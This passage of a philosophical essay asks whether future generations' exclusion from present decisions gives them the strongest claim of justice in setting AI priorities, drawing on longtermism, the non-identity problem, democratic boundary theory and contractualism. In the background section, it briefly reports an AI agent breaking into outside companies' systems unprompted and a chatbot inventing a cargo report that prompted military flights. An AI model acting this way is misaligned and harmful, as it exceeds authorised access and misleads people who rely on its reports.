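# Do Future Generations Have the Strongest Claim of Justice in Setting AI Priorities?

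## The dispute over AI priorities and the argument from future generations

People who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence disagree about where to begin. Many work on present AI harms, which affect people living now, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and wrongful denial of services. Others work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. They fear that humans will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. Research money, regulators' time and public attention are scarce, and some critics hold that devoting them to preventing catastrophe is unjust to the disadvantaged people whom AI already harms. One reply, the future-generations argument, is that justice itself requires giving priority to preventing AI catastrophe, because it gives priority to future people, who have no voice in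 present decisions and would lose most if humanity died out.

The two kinds of work are usually called AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis, with safety researchers asking what happens once machines can rival humanity for control and ethicists studying bias, deepfakes, privacy or AI's energy use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers mostly on anticipating risks from growing capabilities, but the same concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance recurred in both. The ethics sample came from two conferences and much of the safety sample from a chosen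 list of laboratories and researchers, so the comparison probably represents the central work in each field better than the work at its margins.

### From the 2023 letters to late 2026

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Few outsiders noticed this hostility until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that another group of researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and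 away from harms the industry was already causing.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The statement does not mention future generations, so a person could sign it purely for the sake of people now alive.

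Critics answered within weeks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence might itself do harm by distracting regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. The ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissed the existential risk as a ghost story. Hinton said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was the more serious threat.

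Häggström expected to find the AI safety and AI ethics camps each telling the other to be quiet, but concluded that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He writes as a safety researcher and relies on his reading of the literature rather than a count. Bristow and colleagues record grievances that such a reading can miss. They report that some ethicists lost professional standing for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now advertise their concern about catastrophe, and that some heard their subject described as a set of "pet issues".

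Two disagreements underlie the grievances, one about probability and one about values. Bristow and colleagues think the root of the quarrel is probability, because safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable AI will become possible to build, while ethicists have tended to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. But the sides also differ on values, whatever probability they assign. On this account, safety work expresses mainly utilitarian values and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics work expresses egalitarian values, or prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to whoever is worst off. The argument from future generations addresses only the disagreement about values, so it gives someone who thinks the catastrophe cannot happen no reason to prioritize preventing it. That position has become harder to hold, however,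 since AI agents began breaking into outside companies' systems unprompted, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

By late 2026 the dispute over whether to prioritise AI's extinction risk or its present harms did not follow party lines. Warnings from former employees of the leading AI companies had reopened the question of extinction, and Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), noted that opinions about it followed no neat ideological pattern. He thought the debate largely beside the point, because a chatbot's invented report about a Chinese ship's cargo had already led American military planes to take off. On 14 September two left-wing American outlets published opposing views. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged fear and aggressive regulation, while Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction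 from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accused executives of distracting the public from data centers and AI in war. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, sided with Lennard in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), describing the situation as "regulatory capture", in which public rules are changed to suit the firms they should restrain. Yet on 12 November four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued five AI companies to stop them developing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs cite both past cyberattacks and the companies' own admissions that their technology might one day destroy humanity. Some campaigners now treat the two causes as one, as themayadecline (2026) does in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, a left-wing organiser's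 post to the safety community that presents both as a fight to check corporate power.

Such alliances ease the dispute but do not settle the question of principle, because a regulator or funder that can do only one thing next must still put some claims ahead of others.

### The objection from justice and the reply to it

Critics of putting catastrophe first argue that AI systems already injure people, and that the injuries fall hardest on those least able to resist, such as applicants whom biased software rejects, workers who label disturbing images for low pay, and claimants whom automated systems wrongly cut off from benefits. None of them chose these systems, and few have any say over how companies and governments use them. On this view, justice gives them an early claim to help, and a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of their rights. The critics add that most of those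 who would have them wait are educated and comfortable, and unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone does. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, also object to the method. They argue that once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless line of future generations, no wrong done today can compete, and the ranking is settled before anyone has discussed it. They accept that future individuals matter and that the living should try to leave them a decent world, but they reject this calculation.

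A defender of work on catastrophic risks could answer that the danger to living people is enough to justify that work. Häggström wants to drop the label "long-term" for safety work because many experts expect the critical period to come within years. A defender who appeals to future generations would instead dispute the critic's view of who is powerless.

Its wording goes back to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and the best-known advocate of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in a strong version, *the* key priority. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a *New York Times* essay, MacAskill calls future people "utterly disenfranchised" and "the true silent majority". They cannot vote, lobby or run for office, so politicians have little incentive to think about them, and they cannot write articles or march in the streets. He adds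 in his book *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted by a reviewer for The Conversation, that they cannot bargain or trade with the living, so they have little influence in the market either. The reviewer reports that MacAskill regards concern for them as an extension of civil rights and women's suffrage.

Calling future people "disenfranchised" implies that they lack a vote or other say in decisions and that they have a claim to one. MacAskill's list shows only that they lack a say, while the comparison with suffrage assumes that people who do not yet exist can have such a claim.

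Among the challenges that will shape their lives, MacAskill puts advanced AI first. Bad political actors might use it to entrench their power for good, or people might lose control of it and end up with as little influence over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. Combined with the critic's own standard, his remarks give an argument in five steps:

1. Justice gives special weight to people who are shut out of decisions that affect them.
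2. Future people are wholly shut out of present decisions.
3. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on future people.
4. Action now can lower the risk of such a catastrophe.
5. So, by the objector's own standard, the claims of future people come first.

This numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. The first step comes from the critic and most of the next three come from MacAskill, whose essay does not include the fifth. He asks the living to give future people "fair consideration" and to act as trustees for all of humanity. He denies that longtermism means sacrificing the present, and he expects the best policies for the living and for their descendants to overlap a good deal, citing the control of AI as one example.

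The argument appeals to consistency, so a person can use it without believing its first step, as long as the critic believes it. A critic who objects to a biased hiring system partly because the rejected applicants had no part in the decision to use it needs to explain why the far more complete exclusion of future people should count for less. Timing alone seems a poor reason. In MacAskill's example, a hiker drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the path, and it makes no difference whether a child will cut herself next week or a century from now.

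The third step depends on how much human life lies ahead. MacAskill puts the total of all human life so far at about four trillion years. If a population one tenth the size of today's lasted a million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species, it would live some 800 trillion more years. Over 99% of human life would then lie ahead, and a catastrophe that ended it would take away far more future life than present life. Müller and Spielkamp object to letting headcounts settle what justice requires, and this step reintroduces a headcount with the word "mostly".

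To support the fourth step, MacAskill points to research on what goes on inside AI systems, new forms of governance, and political leaders who prevent arms races. How much any of these lowers the risk is an empirical question, and nobody has a firm figure.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow as stated. "Special weight" may mean correcting for decision-makers' tendency to overlook people who cannot speak up, by deliberately counting their interests in full. That only gives future people's interests the same weight as everyone else's, which is about what MacAskill's "fair consideration" amounts to. "Special weight" may instead mean that an excluded person's claim counts for more than an equal claim from someone with a vote. This helps future people against comfortable voters, but much less against a badly paid data worker in a poor country, who has no vote where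 the AI companies have their headquarters and is also shut out in practice. To show that future people's claims come first, rather than just being strong, the argument needs another premise about how large each person's stake is or how many people have one.

### People who may never exist

Which people will exist in the future, and whether any will, depends partly on what people do now, and philosophers classify people accordingly. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gives the example of Clare, who knows that a child she conceives now would have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, from a different egg and sperm, who would live to eighty. Clare and everyone else already alive are necessary people, because they exist whichever option she chooses. Both children are contingent people,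 because each would exist on only one of the options. If Clare conceives now, the child she would have had two months later is a merely possible person, a contingent person who, because of her choice, never exists.

In the case of AI, this distinction makes almost everyone in the third premise contingent. People now living are necessary, but people born centuries from now will exist only if humanity survives, and which of them exist will depend on many choices made in the meantime. If humanity goes extinct soon, all of them are merely possible.

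Even if humanity survives, which people will exist depends on present choices, and this gives rise to the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out a case of Parfit's in which a community must choose between conserving and depleting certain natural resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that, so it seems plainly wrong. But a policy on that scale changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, and even a moment's delay in conception is enough to produce a different child. After two centuries, the people living under depletion would be people who would never have been born under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has made none of them worse off. If what is bad must be bad for someone, as is commonly thought, then the community seems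 to have done nothing wrong.

Few philosophers accept that result. Parfit held that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people, so the community should conserve, and its reasons are as strong as if the same individuals would live either way. Others take what he called a Two-Tier View, on which such reasons are real but weaker. David Boonin, in his book on the problem, concludes that an act which is worse for nobody cannot be wrong, though he admits that this is hard to believe of a policy that would kill tens of thousands of people centuries later. The choice among these positions matters a good deal for AI. If a catastrophe left humanity alive under a permanent tyranny, the tyranny's later subjects would owe their existence to the events that produced it, just as the depleters' descendants owe theirs to the depletion. On the Two-Tier View, their claims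 would still count but would be weaker, which is a serious problem for an argument that depends on those claims coming first.

Depletion changes which people will exist, but extinction means that no more people will exist, so there is no later generation whose poor lives we could compare with the better lives of another. It then matters whether existing can ever be better for someone than never existing.

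Those who answer no argue that one outcome is "better for" a person only if the other would have been worse for that person. Never existing cannot be worse for anyone, because there would be no person for it to be worse for. So existence, however happy, cannot be better for a person than never existing. Some of them infer that extinction wrongs none of the people who would have come later.

Those who answer yes count never existing as zero well-being. A good life contains a positive amount, so they conclude that it is better than never existing. Critics find this puzzling because it seems to assign a level of well-being when there is no person to have it.

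Parfit tried to keep the appeal of the second answer while avoiding the puzzle. He granted that never existing would not have been worse for anyone, but held that being brought into existence can still be *good* for a person, because a good life is good in itself, without comparison. His strongest evidence is the opposite case, in which Sam's life would consist of fifty years of suffering. Causing Sam to exist is surely bad for Sam, even though Sam would not otherwise have existed to be better off. If so, existence can be bad for a person without a comparison, and Parfit saw no principled way to accept this for harms but reject it for benefits. An opponent can reply that the duty to avoid creating misery is stronger than any reason to create happiness, and Parfit conceded that this might be true to some degree.

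Philosophers remain divided between the two answers. Someone who gives the first can still accept that an AI catastrophe would be a disaster for everyone alive when it struck, but cannot easily accept the third premise if the catastrophe is extinction.

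## Whether people who do not yet exist can be disenfranchised

The future-generations argument relies on the premise that future people are wholly shut out of present decisions, which is true as a description. Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, calls people born beyond a distant horizon "voiceless and toothless", for much the same reasons MacAskill gives.

A person can lack a vote without suffering an injustice. Angell (2019), in *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, describes Donald, an American who spends a few weeks visiting the bars and beaches of Cancún. Mexican law sets the bars' closing time and Donald has no vote on it, yet hardly anyone would say that Mexico has disenfranchised him. A Mexican citizen who is unconscious in hospital on election day cannot vote either, but she still has a claim to a vote. Future people are also unable to vote, but they are disenfranchised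 only if they have such a claim.

Campos suggests a quick way to test whether such claims hold over long periods. We are the future people of the Middle Ages, so we can ask whether medieval landlords governed us, or whether a long-dead dictator represented us when he spoke about his nation's future. Campos finds that his students disagree about these questions even when they all accept moral duties to the future. The test proves little by itself, since our intuitions about the past may reflect only that it is too late to change it. But it does show that anyone who calls future people disenfranchised has to argue for the claim, and cannot infer it just from the fact that they have no say today.

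Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks no such argument can succeed. He holds that a right to participate belongs to political agents, and that the unborn are not agents in our world. A government may appoint someone to speak for their interests, and may make better decisions as a result, but on his view the unborn have no right to such an appointment. His conclusion follows partly from his definition, because he restricts the right to participate to competent adults from the start. Whether that restriction is fair depends on why anyone should have a say in a decision.

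### Two principles about who should have a say

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in which decisions the boundary problem. *Who Should Decide?* (Bengtson 2020) discusses the two leading answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone relevantly affected by a decision should have influence over it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a law should have a say in making it. A person who breathes smoke from a neighbouring country's factories is affected by that country's laws without being subject to them, while someone who owns no car is subject to the local parking code but may hardly be affected by it. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to subjection when she argued that women, who had the right to mount the scaffold, should also have the right to enter the legislature.

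The all-affected principle seems to favour the unborn, since they will live with the climate and machines that the living leave behind. Who it includes depends on what "affected" means. Suppose a town must choose between two projects, one of which would change only Ana's life and the other only Ben's. If only the people the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can tell whether Ana or Ben has a vote until the voting is over. The political theorist Robert Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone any possible decision might affect. As Angell quotes him, that includes "everyone in all possible future worlds", and so even people who may never exist.

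Goodin accepts this as an ideal, though an impractical one, while many others take it as proof that the principle is absurd. Lagerspetz objects that people turned to the principle to draw boundaries, and that it cannot help them do that if ideally there would be no boundaries. Goodin's reading also creates a problem for the future-generations argument, because if everyone has a claim to a say in everything, nearly everyone is disenfranchised about nearly everything, and future people no longer stand out.

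The all-subjected principle may include the unborn, even though nobody can obey a law before being born. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), point out that legislators usually write laws without a time limit. A law against theft binds whoever comes within its scope until someone amends or repeals it. An American relief act of 2020 was an exception, since it sent payments to people who had filed a tax return for 2019, a group nobody can join later. Whether people who will come within a law's scope in fifty years should have a say now depends on how soon and how certainly a law must bind people to entitle them to a say. If it must bind them "immediately and with absolute certainty", many present voters would lose their say on many laws. If "sooner or later, with some likelihood" is enough, the unborn seem to qualify.

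Goodin and Arrhenius also consider excluding people whom a law will bind only later, on the ground that they could have avoided being bound by it. This reason applies to someone who moves to Sweden to run a betting website, knowing that Swedish law forbids it, much as a person who builds a house beside a smoky factory has little ground to complain of the smoke. It does not apply to people born in Sweden, who had no such choice.

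Bengtson describes a case in which the claim of the unborn looks strong. A country decides that everyone born after a certain date must serve a year in the army at nineteen. The army has enough soldiers, but the voters think military discipline will improve future citizens' character and don't trust them to choose it for themselves. The law binds people not yet conceived, for their own supposed good, without giving them a say. Bengtson concludes that on the all-subjected principle they have a claim to be included, and extends the point to constitutional rules that take options away from later generations.

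The non-identity problem does not undermine the claim based on the all-subjected principle, because a law can bind a person without making that person worse off. A conscript who owes his existence to the conscription law is still subject to it. But the claim covers only a small part of the dispute about AI. A company that trains a dangerous model passes no law, later generations can repeal most of the laws they inherit, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left for any law to bind. The principle best fits the catastrophe in which humanity survives under a permanent tyranny, because its subjects would live under rules they could never change.

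Bengtson rejects both principles because he thinks the values behind them do not support them. The usual defence of each appeals to self-government, but one vote among millions gives a person almost no control over their own life. He is more sympathetic to the view that democracy matters because it is part of living together as equals. This requires people to respond to one another and adjust to what others do. The living cannot do this with people born centuries from now, so on this view the unborn have no place in present votes, even on climate policy.

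Future people could have a claim to govern themselves once they exist without having a claim to vote now. *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?* (Sjöstedt 2023) compares generations to two people who share a car by taking turns with it rather than dividing up the parts. On this view, each generation is owed its own turn at democracy, and distant generations are owed no part in ours. *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations* (Fritsch) also appeals to turn-taking, arguing that the idea of ruling and being ruled in turn commits democrats to giving later generations a fair turn. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman 2023) disputes that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations in present decisions, and distinguishes having a part in making policy from having the power to settle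 the basic political rules.

Turn-taking explains well why a permanent AI tyranny would be wrong, since later people would never get a turn. It also implies that future people are not disenfranchised now, just as someone who shares a car has not lost it while the other person is driving. Extinction is a harder case, because there would be no later people to be denied a turn.

### Tännsjö's argument that political decisions do not affect later people

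The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, does not cover distant generations. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007) starts with the objection that the principle is either mistaken or utopian, because ordinary political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part in them. Tännsjö rejects including only those affected people who are available, because that might bias the result in their favour, and then it might be better to include no one. He answers the objection by denying that ordinary political decisions affect future people.

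He uses "affect" to mean making people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. He then considers everyone who might live later. A large political decision changes who is born, as in Parfit's depletion case, so after a few generations there are hardly any necessary people, meaning people who would exist whatever was decided. Any who remain probably live somewhere so remote that the decision never affects them.

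People who will be born because of what the living decide owe their existence to that decision, as the depleters' descendants do, so it makes none of them better or worse off. As for merely possible people, Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that failing to bring someone into existence affects anyone. If a political decision affects none of these people, none of them has a claim to a say in it under the all-affected principle.

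He applies the reasoning even to miserable lives. If the living knowingly produced people whose lives were worse than nothing, those people would have reason to protest. Yet a different decision would not have made them better off, because they would never have existed. He disagrees here with Parfit, who thought that causing Sam to exist is bad for Sam.

Audiences often raise the case of nuclear waste with Tännsjö. Whoever lives near a badly built dump in 500 years will want clean water, so careless disposal seems to harm that person. Tännsjö replies that anyone living there whose life is worth living has reason to be glad of the careless policy, because under a careful one that person would never have been born. It would be strange if these people shared an interest that none of them has individually.

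The reply is valid if "affect" means what Tännsjö takes it to mean, but his meaning is narrower than the everyday one. He concedes in a note that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms the person who finds it generations later and dies, presumably because hiding one can need not change who is born. A person whom the waste poisons suffers in the same way, and the cause is just as clear. Yet on his account this person has not been harmed, solely because the waste policy also changed who was conceived. Anyone who thinks that causing an illness is enough to affect the person who falls ill can reject the argument on that ground.

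The argument also applies only to distant generations. Tännsjö exempts children, grandchildren and perhaps one or two generations more, and he expects our ordinary concern for close descendants to cover them. If the dangerous period for AI comes within years, as many experts expect, a catastrophe would strike people already alive, whose claims the argument does not affect. It weakens only the claims of the far more numerous distant people on whom the appeal to the long-term future depends.

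Tännsjö still believes that the careless policy for disposing of nuclear waste is wrong, and infers that a decision can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. A moral theory can explain this, for example by comparing the total well-being that each policy would produce, but a theory of democracy cannot if it treats voting as a way to add up the interests of the people affected.

He therefore turns to what he calls the epistemic model for decisions about the distant future. In this model, people vote to find the right answer rather than to register their interests. It draws on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which shows that if voters are on average more likely than not to judge a question correctly, the majority becomes more likely to be right as more of them vote. Under this model, the living should vote on what they morally ought to do about the future.

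A defender of work on AI catastrophe could accept this whole argument and still hold that preventing extinction matters most, but would need a reason other than exclusion. If Tännsjö is right, distant people are not excluded in the relevant sense, so critics who object to exclusion can consistently reject the future-generations argument.

### What happens if possible people get a vote

Tännsjö admits that one could stretch "affect" to cover bringing people into existence, but says that one may then be equally fanciful about representing them. Suppose one policy would lead to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If every possible person has one vote, the eleven billion win, which seems wrong. Weighting votes in proportion to what each person stands to gain would make the ten billion win instead.

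Gustaf Arrhenius, whose paper opens Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), works out what such a vote would favour. He imagines that every future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person, while living adults vote in their own interest. Each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, which is the difference in how well that person's life goes under the two options being compared. The option with the greater total weight of votes wins. Weighting votes this way presupposes that we can measure everyone's well-being on a single scale with a meaningful zero.

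Let *a* be a person's well-being on option A and *b* the same person's well-being on option B. Each person votes for the option that gives them more well-being, with a weight equal to the difference. If we count votes for A as positive and votes for B as negative, each person contributes *a* − *b*. Summed over the whole population, these contributions equal total well-being on A minus total well-being on B, so A wins whenever its total is larger. This is the same ranking given by total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

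The vote can also include people who would exist only if option A were chosen. If existing can be better or worse than never existing, their stake is the whole value of their lives, with never existing counted as zero. Each guardian casts a vote weighted by that value, for A if their charge's life would be good and against it if that life would be miserable. The votes can still be summed, and the total still ranks the options as total utilitarianism does.

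If existing can be neither better nor worse than never existing, contingent people, who exist under only one of the options, have nothing at stake. Their guardians are indifferent, and we can suppose that they abstain. Only people who exist under both options then decide, and the option that gives them the greater total wins. Arrhenius remarks that most future people are contingent in some choice or other, so in practice present people would "rule the world".

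A hypothetical case shows how much these answers differ. Suppose humanity could end painlessly with the 8 billion people now alive, and each of them would gain 1 unit of well-being, perhaps because they would not have to save anything for successors. If humanity continues instead, 20 billion more people will live, each with a life worth 50 units.

| | Votes for ending | Votes for continuing |
|---|---|---|
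| Existing can be better than never existing | 8 billion × 1 = 8 billion | 20 billion × 50 = 1,000 billion |
| Existing cannot be better than never existing | 8 billion × 1 = 8 billion | 0 |

If existing can be better for a person than never existing, the vote is 125 to 1 for humanity to continue, and even 160 million later people would be enough to cancel the votes of everyone now alive. If it cannot be better, no one votes against ending humanity, even though each living person might hardly notice the benefit.

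Both results are hard to accept. Unanimous extinction for a trivial gain strikes most people as monstrous. The landslide for survival looks better only while the living have little at stake. Suppose that humanity could continue only if the 8 billion people now alive lost everything that makes their lives worth living, a loss of 50 units each. They would cast 400 billion votes against survival and still lose to the 1,000 billion in favor. With enough future people, the living would be outvoted whatever they had at stake.

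Arrhenius therefore says that one can take the result as a reason to reject this kind of representation. Democracy is supposed to give people influence over the decisions that shape their lives, and guardians for possible people would sometimes crowd out the influence of everyone alive. In his own example, which has the same structure, a large enough number of future people whose lives are barely worth living outvote a moderate number with excellent lives. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the judgment that the larger population would be better. Arrhenius leaves open that the vote is instead a new argument *for* that conclusion, derived partly from democratic ideas. Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion on other grounds, has no principled objection to the scheme, though he expects that many people would.

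The derivation depends on several disputable assumptions. Well-being may be the wrong thing to count. A man disgusted by what his neighbours read may be unhappy about it, but that gives him no claim to decide what they read. Influence may also take forms other than a weighted vote, such as a right to speak, to propose measures or to veto them, and Arrhenius suggests that decisions about whether anyone will exist may need special treatment. Giving the guardians a veto on extinction would prevent the painless ending in the invented case without letting a huge future population overrule the living on everything else. But the guardians would have reason to use it only if the people they represent had something at stake.

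The vote shows a weakness in the future-generations argument. Once the guardians represent future people, those people are no longer excluded. If existing can be better than never existing, they still win, because there are so many of them and each has so much at stake. That is a utilitarian reason for putting them first, and it doesn't depend on their earlier lack of a voice. If existing can't be better than never existing, they have no stake in existing, so lacking a vote on whether humanity continues deprives them of nothing.

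### Whether future people are the most excluded

Even if future people have a claim to a say, the future-generations argument must still show that their exclusion matters more than the exclusion its critics have in mind. Exclusion can mean several things, such as having no formal vote or having almost no influence, and a group may be excluded in one sense but not the other.

| Group | Formal vote | Real influence | Power to protest | Chance of later redress |
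|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | None | Only what the living exercise for them | None | Can change inherited laws, but cannot reach the people who made them; none after extinction |
| Children | None in most national elections | Indirect, through parents and publicity | Real, though adults can ignore it | Good, since most will vote within years |
| Foreigners whom a state's policy affects | None in that state | Through their own government, often slight | Real, mostly from a distance | Uncertain; depends on treaties, courts and diplomacy |
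| Disenfranchised prisoners | None while the ban lasts | Slight | Limited and risky | Appeal, release and often a restored vote |
| Citizens who vote but have little influence | Full | Slight | Real | Possible if alliances shift |

Future people rank last, or tie for last, in every column. The gap is widest for protest, which matters because excluded groups have often gained the vote by making themselves hard to ignore. Sjöstedt points to the suffragettes whom British prisons force-fed and the violent struggle over the franchise in South Africa. Children cannot vote, but in many countries they have walked out of school on Fridays to demand climate action. The Swedish schoolgirl who began the strikes could do so because Sweden does not restrict free speech by age. R. George Wight, writing on the American constitution's equal protection clause, observes with some irony that a society that plunders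 its "neighbors in time, rather than space" meets little resistance from them.

Goodin recounts in Bowman's volume how a Latin American friend of the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl warned his readers not to dismiss the idea as absurd. Latin Americans had no vote in those elections, but they had governments that could complain and newspapers that could embarrass Washington, while people who will live in the twenty-fourth century have no governments or newspapers to object on their behalf.

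However, a vote does not guarantee influence. Bengtson describes a religious minority in a community whose non-religious majority always votes together. The minority votes in every election and always loses. Its members have more formal power than any child or foreigner, but the majority may ignore them for longer than it can ignore a seventeen-year-old, who will have a vote next year. They are easy to overlook if we consider only people who cannot vote.

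Having no influence of one's own also differs from having one's interests neglected. John Stuart Mill, whom Sjöstedt quotes, warned that without its natural defenders "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked", but this does not mean it always is overlooked. Many living people care about their descendants, and Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* notes that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, public finances and early schooling, even though democratic politics is biased towards quick results. A prisoner or a foreign data worker may have more ways to protest than future generations do, but fewer people who want to listen.

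So future people do have the least power of all these groups. That can make their claim easier to overlook, but it does not create the claim or determine how strong it is. If having the least power meant having the strongest claim, the dead and people who could exist but never will would be strong claimants too. The dead cannot vote, march or complain either. Bengtson argues that the all-affected principle would sometimes include them, if decisions can harm people after their death, and he takes that possibility seriously. But the dead could at least state their wishes while alive, and a will can carry some of those wishes forward. People who will never exist do not get that chance, so they have the least voice of all. Few of those who call future people disenfranchised would put the claims of these merely possible people ahead of everyone else's.

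The groups also differ in what anyone could do about their exclusion. A legislature could restore a prisoner's vote this year, and a company could consult the workers who label its images before it changes their pay. If either refuses, it denies something to identifiable people who could have received it. Nobody can give a ballot to a person who will be born in 2300. The living can only appoint, or refuse to appoint, someone to speak for that person. Future people are therefore more completely excluded than prisoners or workers, but it is less clear that anyone is denying them something.

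This gives critics of catastrophe-first priorities an answer to the charge of inconsistency. They can say they objected to people with power over AI refusing to hear workers, applicants and claimants who could be heard now and whom the decisions affect in any sense of the word, rather than to voicelessness as such. A defender of future people can reply that a grave enough loss would matter even if nobody could have consulted those who bear it. That reply depends on the size of the loss and, for extinction, on whether anyone other than the last generation loses anything.

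## Who bears the cost if humanity dies out

Parfit opens his paper on future people by imagining that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Parfit asks whether that would be bad, and whether these people would have acted wrongly. The extinction hurts none of them, since nobody dies early and everyone gets what they chose. If they did act wrongly, the obvious explanation is that they denied life to everyone who would have come later, but those people never exist.

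The third premise of the future-generations argument, that an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on future people, faces the same difficulty. If humanity dies out, the people who would supposedly bear the loss will never exist. This is a problem if an act is wrong only when there is or will be someone whom it has wronged, a principle Parfit called the No Complainants Claim. He granted that the claim has force, but thought it described only the part of morality that concerns not treating people badly, which anyone can satisfy by doing nothing. Morality also includes benevolence, which gives people reasons to do what is good for others. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that Parfit promised to return to the claim later in his paper, which was published after his death, but never did.

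Even if the No Complainants Claim is false as an account of all wrongdoing, the premise still faces a problem. Smashing an ancient cave painting that nobody will ever see may be wrong without wronging anyone. But a claim of justice, as philosophers commonly use the phrase, belongs to someone who is owed something and can complain if others withhold it. An argument that justice puts future people first therefore needs complainants.

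### Finneron-Burns's contractualist argument

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right if it falls under principles that no one could reasonably reject, so right and wrong depend on the objections people could raise. For Scanlon, a person cannot reject a principle merely because it would make the world worse, apart from how anyone's life goes. Only individuals' own reasons count, so people cannot combine many small objections into one large one.

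Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks which objections to human extinction Scanlon's theory supports. She considers four: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, it would bring existing people pain or death, and it would cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. Apart from its effects on particular people, the loss of civilisation is an impersonal loss, which is not a valid objection under Scanlon's theory.

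Beard and Kaczmarek quote at length Finneron-Burns's case against counting the missing births. Contractualists test a principle by asking what burdens people would bear if everyone followed it. If a principle permits a couple not to create a particular child, and they follow it, the child never exists, so nobody bears the burden of not having been created. Finneron-Burns concludes that others owe a justification only to people who did, do or will exist. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is not itself an interest, because a person must exist to have interests. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, and their objections weighed enough, almost any ordinary activity would be wrong, since almost any activity prevents somebody from coming to exist.

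On this view, if an AI system killed everyone, about eight billion people would be wronged, each as a murder victim is. The loss of all later lives, which on MacAskill's figures make up over 99% of human life, would not add to the wrong. The people in Parfit's example, who choose to live for a thousand years and have no children, would do nothing wrong as long as none of them found it distressing to be the last.

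### Whether anyone can have a claim to be brought into existence

Beard and Kaczmarek, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, deny that contractualism requires this result. Before giving their own reply, they consider two others. The first draws on negligence. A driver who speeds past a school and by luck hits no one has still disregarded the children's interests, so it seems possible to wrong people without burdening them, and perhaps that includes people who never exist. Finneron-Burns answers that real people can be in the position of a child beside that road, but nobody can be in the position of never existing. The second reply treats never existing as a life with zero wellbeing, which makes it a burden compared with a good life. Beard and Kaczmarek think this leads straight to the paralysis that Finneron-Burns warns of, because almost every principle affects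 who comes to exist, so some possible person would have a strong reason to reject it.

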